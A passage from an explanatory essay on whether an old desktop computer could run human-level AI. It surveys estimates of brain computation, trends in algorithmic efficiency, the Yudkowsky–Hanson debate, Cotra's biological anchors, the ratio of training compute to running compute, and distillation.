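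The physics is in dispute too. Yudkowsky asked how a synapse could be near the physical limit when it uses about 10,000 molecules to pass on each signal, which the cell must then collect and pump back. Cannell answered with his argument about noisy multiplication, but this did not persuade Yudkowsky. Two physicists Carlsmith consulted also leaned in different directions. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert presumes that evolution has made the brain highly efficient because the brain uses so much of the body's energy.

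In 2023 a reader organised a contest to check Cannell's calculations, which drew more than a hundred technical comments. Four people, including Byrnes and DaemonicSigil, won $150 each, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). DaemonicSigil had already argued against Cannell's view in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023).

Cannell had given about 10^-14 joules as the theoretical minimum for sending one bit one millimetre along a wire. The clearest counterexample was a commercially available 100-metre coaxial cable, which a contestant calculated needs only about a two-hundredth of that energy per bit per millimetre. The cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, so Cannell's figure may still be realistic for small wires, but it is a limit of current engineering rather than a law of physics. The organiser, who had once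 given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it but still found many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible.

### Why nobody has a lower limit

A proof that human-level intelligence needs more than 10^10 FLOP/s would show that the reference desktop is too slow. The closest existing argument is that a 286 is too slow to process every pixel of live video. That does not rule out the desktop, which at peak speed could do about a thousand operations on each pixel.

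The objection is weaker than it looks, even for the 286. Suppose the computer has to find a ball in a greyscale picture of 320 by 240 pixels, and does nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel, a common way to pick out edges. A 286 at 12.5 MHz would take about 1.1 seconds per picture, which is too slow to catch a ball thrown across a room. But the program could look at only one pixel in sixteen, which would take 0.07 seconds, and then follow the ball by checking only the area around it. Engineers used similar shortcuts when all computers were slow. The human eye is similar in that it sees sharply only in a small area at the centre of its view.

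A proof that a task requires some minimum amount of computation has to rule out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Showing that one method is too slow is not enough. Such proofs are hard to find even for problems that mathematicians can define exactly, and nobody has an exact definition of a capable person's intellectual work. A program can also save computation by storing answers in advance, so the proof would have to take memory into account.

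The amount of computation that human-level AI can be proved to need is very small. A program must at least read its input and write its output, which takes perhaps a few dozen operations a second if it does the work of someone at a keyboard. Carlsmith's lowest estimate for the brain is hundreds of billions of times higher, and the reference desktop falls between the two. Each time a program does a person's work on a smaller computer, it lowers the amount of computation known to be enough for that kind of work. No experiment so far has raised the proven minimum.

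## How fast AI programs have become more efficient

No one has proven a minimum size for a human-level program, so the best guide to how small one could become is how fast AI programs have improved so far. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computation the most efficient program of each year needs to reach it. If a test score took 10^21 FLOP of training in 2024 and 10^20 in 2025, efficiency improved tenfold that year.

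Most measurements are of training, as in this example. The reference desktop would only have to run the finished program, and savings in training do not produce equal savings in running it.

### Training with less computation

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published the first well-known figure, which was for image recognition. They calculated that matching AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 started the deep learning boom, took 44 times less computation by 2019. Yudkowsky used the same 44-fold improvement over seven years when he talked to Ngo in 2021. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, with the computation needed halving roughly every eight months.

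Newer estimates are mostly higher, but no more certain. Ho reviews them in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho's best guess is that the training computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that it falls about sixfold a year.

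The range is wide partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so researchers have few models to compare. The simplest method is to draw a line through models with similar scores, but a single unusual pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. At that pace, the computation needed would fall more than 200 million-fold (5^12) in a year. Statistical models give less erratic estimates, but the one in Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the paper's growth rate up to nine times too high.

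Even a tenfold improvement a year would make the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with their designs, which are not very different. Ho thinks that better training data explains part of the discrepancy, and that some improvements save more computation in larger models.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the improvement came from better training data. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained the older Llama 2 mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 probably retains more information from sources such as obscure 2008 forum posts, but no benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) covers that material.

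For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest pair by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold in six years.

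This result is especially relevant to the reference desktop because a model suited to a training budget of 10^19 FLOP would fit in its memory. By the common rule of thumb of training on about twenty tokens per parameter, that model would have about 300 million parameters. Patel and Han warn that their result depends on their benchmarks and on the recipe they chose for each year. They also think the main benefit of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which their small runs could not measure.

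### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold improvement. They started with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components changed this amount by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer itself, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlap.

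The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the transformer appeared in 2017. A model's error has a part that no amount of training can remove. The rest falls in proportion to C^−a, where C is the training computation. For the modern transformer, a was about 0.093, so ten times the computation cut the removable error by about 19%.

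The LSTM had a smaller exponent than the transformer, so each tenfold increase in computation helped it less and it fell further behind. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Removing the components that researchers had added to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed its exponent, so the benefit of those components is about the same at every scale.

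Extending these curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a total improvement of about 3,360-fold since 2012. It is the product of three factors:

- The change from the LSTM to early transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and training data contributes 3.7. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used, until DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that the two should grow in equal proportion.
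- Everything else contributes 2.6.

The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total improvement when measured logarithmically. At a budget of 10^16 FLOP, the total improvement may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better hardware over ten years.

Training a model that fills the reference desktop's memory, with about 700 million parameters, takes roughly 6 × 10^19 FLOP by the twenty-token rule, or 1/200 of the 2023 budget. The transformer's advantage at this size should be much closer to the 77-fold that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2017 budgets than to the full 3,360. Someone who wants a small program has therefore gained much less from recent progress than the headline figures suggest.

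A serious weakness of this evidence is that the largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the paper extrapolates its curves over five orders of magnitude to reach modern budgets. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so LSTMs might not have fallen so far behind with more careful tuning. The result from small models, which is the relevant one for an old desktop, needs much less extrapolation.

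### Running with less computation

Training a model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token, while running it takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer who needs 100 times less training computation would use a model a tenth the size and train it on a tenth of the text. The computation needed to run the model then falls only tenfold. If the training computation needed halves every eight months, model size would halve every sixteen.

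Developers can make a small model more capable by training it on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by August 2025, recent models with public parameters had been trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the rule suggests. Such a model takes less computation to run than a larger model of equal ability but more to train, so the gain partly comes from shifting computation from running to training.

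In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) directly measured progress in getting the same performance from smaller models. They trained a family of small reference models and estimated how well larger models of the same kind would score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. They then calculated how many parameters a reference model would need to match any other given model. Dividing that number by the given model's actual number of parameters gives the model's "capability density". For example, a model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

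Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral's release. But Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it on more text than that, without improving the algorithm.

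The price of using AI has also fallen quickly. Xiao and colleagues calculate that it fell 267-fold in about two years from January 2023 for a model as good as GPT-3.5. Thompson and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of this decline comes from competition and cheaper hardware, neither of which would help AI run on an old computer.

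Another measure of progress is how long the best AI performance takes to reach a computer that people can own. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters scored 74% in July 2025, almost the same as the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024.

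Small models have continued to improve. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists the best model that could run at a usable speed on the top MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. Its score on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. This is equivalent to the score doubling every 10.7 months, which the article calls a doubling of intelligence, though twice the score doesn't necessarily mean twice the intelligence. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits easily on a gaming graphics card.

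Models that fit on a gaming card probably still lag the best models by several months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was six to seven months on tests of hacking ability and about seven on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Most of those open models are too big for a gaming card.

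A model as good as Qwen3.6 27B would have to shrink about 43-fold, or between five and six halvings, to fit into the reference desktop's 0.35 GB of free memory. Such a model would arrive in late 2027 if the required size halves every 3.3 months, or in late 2029 if it halves every eight months.

Even then, the computation for a complete answer might not have fallen as much, because newer models often write more tokens of reasoning first. If a new model is a tenth the size of an old one but writes ten times as many tokens, the total computation is unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improves a model about as much as ten times more training computation would, but requires much more computation each time somebody uses the model.

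### Seventeen halvings

Suppose a human-level program needs 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain. The reference desktop would be 100,000 times too slow to run it. Halving the computing power the program needs seventeen times would be enough to make up the difference, since 2^17 is about 131,000. At one halving every eight months, this would take a little over eleven years. If the program needed only 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range, ten halvings would be enough. The next table gives the time at other measured rates.

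| Measured rate | Saving per year | Time for 1,000-fold | Time for 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, 2023–2024 (Xiao and colleagues) | 12× | 3 years | 5 years |
| Training, best guess of 2026 (Epoch AI) | 10× | 3 years | 5 years |
| Training, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8× | 7 years | 11 years |
| Training, growing budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1× | 9 years | 16 years |
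| Training at 10^19 FLOP (Patel and Han) | 1.57× | 15 years | 26 years |
| Training at 10^16 FLOP (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.3× | 25 years | 42 years |

Only the first row is about running a model. The others are based on the assumption that the computation needed to run a model falls as fast as the computation needed to train it. If model size falls only with the square root of training computation, as under the Chinchilla rule, the eleven years become twenty-two.

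If the first human-level program ran at 10^15 FLOP/s and appeared at the end of 2026, halving its compute needs every eight months would bring it to the reference desktop in early 2038. If it instead needed the 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s that forecasters on Metaculus expected, it would take eight more halvings, or over five more years. The Pentium 4 that ran a language model reached only a tenth of its peak speed, and allowing for that adds another two years. Yudkowsky's 1996 home PC was fifty times slower than the reference desktop, so reaching it would take about four more years.

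If the 22,000-fold estimate is roughly right, the claim about desktops does not require unprecedented progress, because language models became more efficient by a comparable factor in about a decade. But the methods at the start of that decade were new and, for modern budgets, very inefficient.

### Why the trend may stop earlier

Some of the largest past gains can't happen again, because developers who already use transformers can't save computation by switching from LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. Progress could continue at the old rate only with new inventions of similar importance that also work in small models.

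Gains from better data could also run out. The collections that Patel and Han compared are mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can discard its bad pages only once. Artificial data may avoid this limit, though Patel and Han did not test it. Small models often learn from a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of its training computation, not counting the computation used to train the original.

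Stored knowledge sets a firmer limit. If the densing law applied to facts, fixed-size models' scores on Li's factual questions would have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The trend described by the densing law must slow down for small models, although it may continue for larger ones. If the number of parameters needed for a given performance kept halving every 3.3 months, a model with only about 2 million parameters would match Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, by December 2026. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the highest capacity that Morris and colleagues found for ordinary training, 2 million parameters store less than 1 MB. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English alone takes more than that, and Mistral 7B also contains knowledge of geography, history and programming.

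If a program looked up facts on disk, it would need parameters only for skills and language. Nobody has measured how few would be enough, but if most of a large model's parameters hold facts, the program could need far fewer. Keeping facts on disk is probably the most promising way to make a human-level program small.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what small models can do, because developers train them on material that resembles the tests. Epoch AI's figures for consumer hardware include an example. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, released in August 2025 with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from early 2024, scored 47%. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, Hunyuan scored 52% and Opus 70%.

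*How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Ho thinks such effects justify only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, since models do apply some of what they learn to new tasks. The effect could be larger for human-level AI, because benchmarks don't cover most of a person's job.

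Chess programs show what a slowdown might look like. Halving their computing power weakens them only a little on fast computers but a great deal on slow ones. If language models behave the same way, the first few of the seventeen halvings will be much easier than the last few.

### The 2008 debate in hindsight

Yudkowsky guessed that a 2008 desktop might be enough for human-level AI during a debate with Hanson about what drives progress in AI. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) reviewed the book of their debate and asked whose readers would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years. Yudkowsky did better on some questions. He dismissed Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson found promising, and expected AI to arrive before brain emulation. Hanson was right that AI projects would adopt similar designs and benefit from each other's improvements.

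1a3orn judged that Hanson was much closer than Yudkowsky to being right about computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware and did not think AI needed enormous computers. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". AlexNet fits Hanson's description well. Its main ingredients already existed, but its creators ran it on graphics cards, which let them train a much larger network than before. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in major training runs doubled about every six months.

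Events since the review have added to Hanson's case. No company has built a leading model on hardware comparable to a desktop computer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

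Yudkowsky's defenders reply that running a program takes much less computing power than finding it. In their view, the data centres are searching by brute force for a set of parameters that a much smaller computer can then use. This reply was fairly weak in 2023, because the models that ran on a laptop were much worse than GPT-4. It is stronger now that a gaming card can run models close to the best of the recent past. Critics can still answer that such models fall short of people, that they do not keep learning as people do, and that a 2025 gaming card does about 2,000 times as much arithmetic as a 2008 desktop.

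The defenders also imagine sending the 2017 paper on transformers back to 2008. They think researchers would have made a lot of progress with the hardware of the time, whereas modern chips without the paper would have been of little use for years. Gundlach and colleagues' results are evidence against the first claim. On the smallest compute budgets they tested, transformers and all the later improvements together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, so the researchers of 2008 would have gained only a modest part of the benefit until they built bigger machines.

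The same results partly support Yudkowsky's belief that a few big ideas matter most. A single design change accounts for 72% of the improvement at 2023 budgets, again counted in multiplications. But that change gives its full benefit only with a great deal of hardware, as Hanson would have expected. Patel and Han's finding about data also fits the view of Hanson, who stressed people's accumulated knowledge and not just the design of the mind that uses it.

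So Hanson gave the better forecast of how people would develop AI, which was the more important question for predicting the 2010s and 2020s. The debate's record does much less to settle the claim about desktops, because that claim is about what is possible. In 2021, Yudkowsky attributed the heavy use of computing power to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". That explanation would fit almost any level of spending on data centres, so the spending can neither refute nor support it.

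## The cost of finding and training the program

Even if the reference desktop could run a human-level program, someone would first have to discover a method that works and then train the program, and the desktop might be useless for both steps.

### Training on the reference desktop

Training a neural network takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, three times as much as running it. The computer first predicts the token, which takes the usual 2 FLOP per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, which takes about 4 more.

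Take a model with 500 million parameters, which fits in the desktop's memory. By the rule of thumb of twenty tokens per parameter, its developers would train it on 10 billion tokens, or around 40 GB of text. The computation comes to:

6 × (5 × 10^8) × 10^10 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

The desktop would take 3 × 10^9 seconds, or about 95 years, at its peak of 10^10 FLOP/s, and 950 years at a more realistic tenth of that speed. Many developers now train small models on twenty times the rule's amount of text, which would take the desktop 1,900 years even at peak speed.

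The desktop also has too little memory to train the model. A finished model at 4 bits needs half a byte per parameter, but a common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store its precise value, its latest correction and two running averages that steady the corrections. The 500-million-parameter model would therefore take up 8 GB, sixteen times the desktop's memory. The largest model the desktop could train in its 0.35 GB of free memory would have about 22 million parameters, not many more than the 15-million-parameter model that EXO Labs ran on a Pentium II. Training that 22-million-parameter model by the twenty-token rule would take the desktop about ten weeks at peak speed.

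The 500-million-parameter model is easy to train on larger computers. A 2025 gaming graphics card could do the arithmetic in three and a half days at peak speed. Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes, at about 10^13 operations a second, could have done it in about five weeks. Researchers in the early 2000s therefore had access to enough computing power to train a model of this size, but nobody knew how to design one.

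The largest training runs need far more computation than any of these machines could supply. The journalist Aatish Bhatia (2026) reports in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* that OpenAI's GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP to train in 2018, and its GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 in 2026, more than fifty million times as much. Epoch AI instead lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

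Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so if the brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, a person's first thirty years take 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP.

| What the computation produces | FLOP | Time on the reference desktop at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 | 57 years |
| A model with 500 million parameters | 3 × 10^19 | 95 years |
| An adult human | 10^23 to 10^24 | 0.3 to 3 million years |
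| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 million years |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | 3 billion years |

GPT-1 is small enough to run on a desktop computer of the early 2000s, but training it on that machine would have taken more than a working lifetime.

In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, passing the estimate for the computation a brain does during a human upbringing. GPT-3.5 could not do the work of a capable adult, so either it learned much less from each operation than a person does or the estimate for the brain is too low.

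### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on comparisons of this kind. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, considers how much computation people would need to train transformative AI using the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra made six estimates, each tied to a fact about biology that she called an anchor, and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it. Epoch AI summarises them:

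| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one person growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

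The neural network anchors start from a network that does as much computation per second as a brain, and estimate how much data it would need. They differ in the "horizon", which is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. The short horizon ranges from one second to about 15 minutes, and the long horizon from 11 days to 30 years.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. The desktop would need about 3 × 10^23 years to do that much computation. This is the only one of the six anchors that includes the search for a good brain design as well as the learning done by one brain.

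The lifetime anchor is the closest to the previous table's range for an upbringing, but it is 10,000 times the top of that range. Byrnes explains the difference in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). Cotra began with 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplied by about 1,000, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterpart, and ruled out the lowest values.

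She had a commercial reason for ruling them out. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind had already used 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. If so little computation could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. Byrnes replies that companies can't use a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered.

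Byrnes also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is already a figure for computers. On the hardware Byrnes had in mind, that much computation would use about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 because engineers do worse than nature would give 200 megawatts, and he sees no reason to do that. But his argument assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike deep learning and that people will be able to understand it, assumptions he does not fully believe himself.

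Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a partly invented dialogue. The brain uses 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers clearly use energy in different ways. He argues that they also use computation in different ways, so we can infer very little about how much an AI will need from how much a brain needs. The requirement falls as people learn more about building minds, so an estimate based on the methods of 2020 is likely to be too high for later years.

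Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that, at that rate, researchers in 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computation used in 2021. He found this absurd, because in 2006 they were only just learning how to train networks with several layers.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reviews her forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The computation available for training, adjusted for better methods, grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra expected. Most of the error came from her assumption about improvements in methods, which she based mainly on one study of image recognition. A later version of her model gives 2030 when it uses the measured rates. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect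 AI before 2050 but notes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared by early 2026. Progress had come mostly from larger data centres and could be measured in FLOP, as Cotra had assumed.

This is a good result for Cotra's way of forecasting when large machines will be powerful enough, but it doesn't help determine how small the machine could be. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, defends the anchors while accepting most of the criticisms he has heard of them. But a bound on how much computation might be needed doesn't rule out smaller programs.

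### Twenty years or 300 million

A brain does roughly the same amount of computation every year. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes noted that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer therefore takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky had estimated that training a human-level AI would take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference of seven orders of magnitude between the two ratios.

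In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The compute used to train it could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He adapted both numbers from Cotra's report, so the ratio is based on a forecast rather than an existing model. The training figure is about a thousand times the compute used in the largest training run of 2026.

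The ratio for real language models is easy to work out. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each of D training tokens. Running takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each of the T tokens that the model handles in a year. The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves:

training ÷ one year of running = 3D ÷ T

People speak at about three tokens a second, or about 10^8 tokens in a year without breaks. At that speed, the ratio is 300 for the model trained on 10 billion tokens and 450,000 for a large model trained on 15 trillion. The ratios would be lower for models that write long chains of reasoning, since they process more tokens to do the same work.

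In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. If training takes three months, the same machines could run a million copies at ten times human speed for another three months, doing the equivalent of 2.5 million years of work. So the ratio for AI may be much lower than Karnofsky's, but it is still thousands of times higher than the human one.

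The human brain may be very large for the amount it learns because human lives are short, an argument Byrnes attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the rule of twenty tokens per parameter calls for 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take 20 million years at three tokens a second. On this view, humans evolved large brains because a larger network learns more from each example, even though it takes more computation to run for the rest of a person's life.

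Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He believes the brain's real capacity is much smaller than its synapse count suggests, and he notes that people's skills tend to level off with practice, which would be odd if their brains needed millions more years of training. But by the same rule, even a network with 100 billion parameters, about the most needed to store 10 GB of knowledge, would need 20,000 years of training.

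Evolution may also have done part of the training, since hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the brain a baby is born with. The ratio of 20 leaves this out. The genome is too small to contain much knowledge, but it could contain a very good learning method. Byrnes accepts that some of the brain's design is finely tuned, but he thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce what matters by trial and error.

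He prefers the explanation that the brain and language models learn by different algorithms. The rule of twenty tokens per parameter comes from experiments on transformers, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for the cortex. Part of the gap also comes from language models learning about almost every subject, far more than an engineer does.

The reference desktop's training time depends heavily on which explanation is right. Suppose a human-level program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to run at human speed. With the human ratio, the desktop could train it in 20 years. With the ratio of 450,000, training would take 450,000 years. With Karnofsky's ratio, it would take 300 million years and about 10^26 FLOP, which is only a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra.

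If Shulman is right, such a small machine probably couldn't match the human ratio. People learn quickly because their brains are large, whereas the designers of a desktop program would have to make it as small as possible and compensate with more training, as developers of small language models already do.

Byrnes also concluded that if a gaming PC can run human-level AI and the ratio is about 20, people could train such an AI on ordinary hardware that no government can trace. He doubts that this matters much for regulation, because even if only a few companies can afford the training, he expects somebody to leak the finished parameters eventually. Adapting a finished model takes far less computation than training one. For the 500-million-parameter model, a million tokens of further training takes 3 × 10^15 FLOP, or three and a half days on the reference desktop at peak speed, but the owner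 would need a training method that uses less memory.

### The experiments before the final run

These training figures all assume the developers already know what to do. Finding out takes experiments, most of which fail. Byrnes guesses that developers would need only one or two full-length training runs, plus many smaller studies. He believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after using results from smaller models to choose its settings.

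Small experiments can still use more computation in total than the final run. A thousand experiments, each with a hundredth of the final run's computation, would use ten times as much as that run. AI companies want larger data centres partly for this reason. Lee (2025) points out in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* that these centres allow more and bigger experiments as well as bigger final runs.

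A researcher with only the reference desktop could run only a few small experiments. Patel and Han's comparisons of training recipes used up to 10^19 FLOP for a single model, which would take the desktop 32 years. An experiment of 10^16 FLOP would take 12 days, so the researcher could do about thirty a year. At that scale the researcher could learn that one design beats another, but might overlook a design whose advantage grows with size, as the transformer's did.

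Byrnes disagrees, noting that people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones. He thinks a startup or a university group could well be the first to find a much better learning algorithm. He also expects a delay between discovery and widespread use. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet to GPT-2, and he guesses a new method would take three to six, because much of the equipment and expertise already exists.

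Nobody has a good estimate of how much computing and human effort it will take to discover the program. Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP for evolution is almost certainly far more than researchers will need, because, unlike evolution, they can work out why an experiment failed and skip many others like it. Much of the effort will be their own thinking, which a count of a data centre's operations leaves out.

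### How a small model learns from a large one

Developers often make a good small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a large one. Ordinary text shows only one continuation of each passage, so a book might follow "the cat sat on the" with "mat". A large model gives a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 40% for "mat", 20% for "floor" and almost nothing for "theorem". The small model learns to match all these probabilities, so each example teaches it more than the book alone would. Training reduces the sum of −p log q over all tokens, where p is the large model's probability for a token and q is the small model's.

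Developers can also have the large model write answers, worked solutions or whole conversations, and train the small model on them as ordinary text. This is simpler and works even when they can't see the large model's probabilities.

Distillation can bring discoveries made on large computers to small ones. Researchers first spend heavily to find a method that works, use it to train a large model, and then train a small model to reproduce as much of the large model's ability as it can hold. Byrnes's idea that a learner needs spare capacity, which it can discard after learning, would explain why the large model has to come first.

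The method doesn't make training possible on the desktop. The small model still takes 3 × 10^19 FLOP to train on 10 billion tokens. If the large model has 100 billion parameters, calculating its probabilities for the same text takes another 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about seventy times as much. That calculation alone would take the desktop more than 6,000 years. The data centre that Lee describes does about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so both steps together would use about 13 seconds of its capacity.

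The result is a 0.25 GB file, which a one-megabit-per-second home broadband connection could have downloaded in just over half an hour in 2003. The person downloading it would pay nothing for the experiments or the large model, but the file could not have existed without them.

A model's size limits how much it can learn through distillation. A small model can learn a large one's way of solving problems and still lack most of its facts. It may also do badly on tasks that the large model's examples did not cover. The success of distillation therefore shows that small models can do more than ordinary training gets out of them, but not that a model with a few hundred million parameters could reach human level.

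### Which of the four questions this answers

Only one of the four questions about the desktop has a clear answer in the training figures. With the methods of 2026, the desktop could not train the program itself. Even a model far below human level would take it about a century to train, and a run as large as the biggest ones would take billions of years. This could change only if someone found a program that ran on 10^10 FLOP/s and learned about as quickly as a child.

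Nobody knows how many experiments it would take to find the program, so it's uncertain whether people could find it at all. But they can search in data centres that do billions of times as much computation as the desktop, and then use distillation to shrink what they find.

A program that took 10^27 FLOP to make could still run on a computer that performs 10^10 FLOP/s, so these figures are not evidence about whether a suitable program exists or whether it would run at human speed.

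## How many copies existing hardware could run

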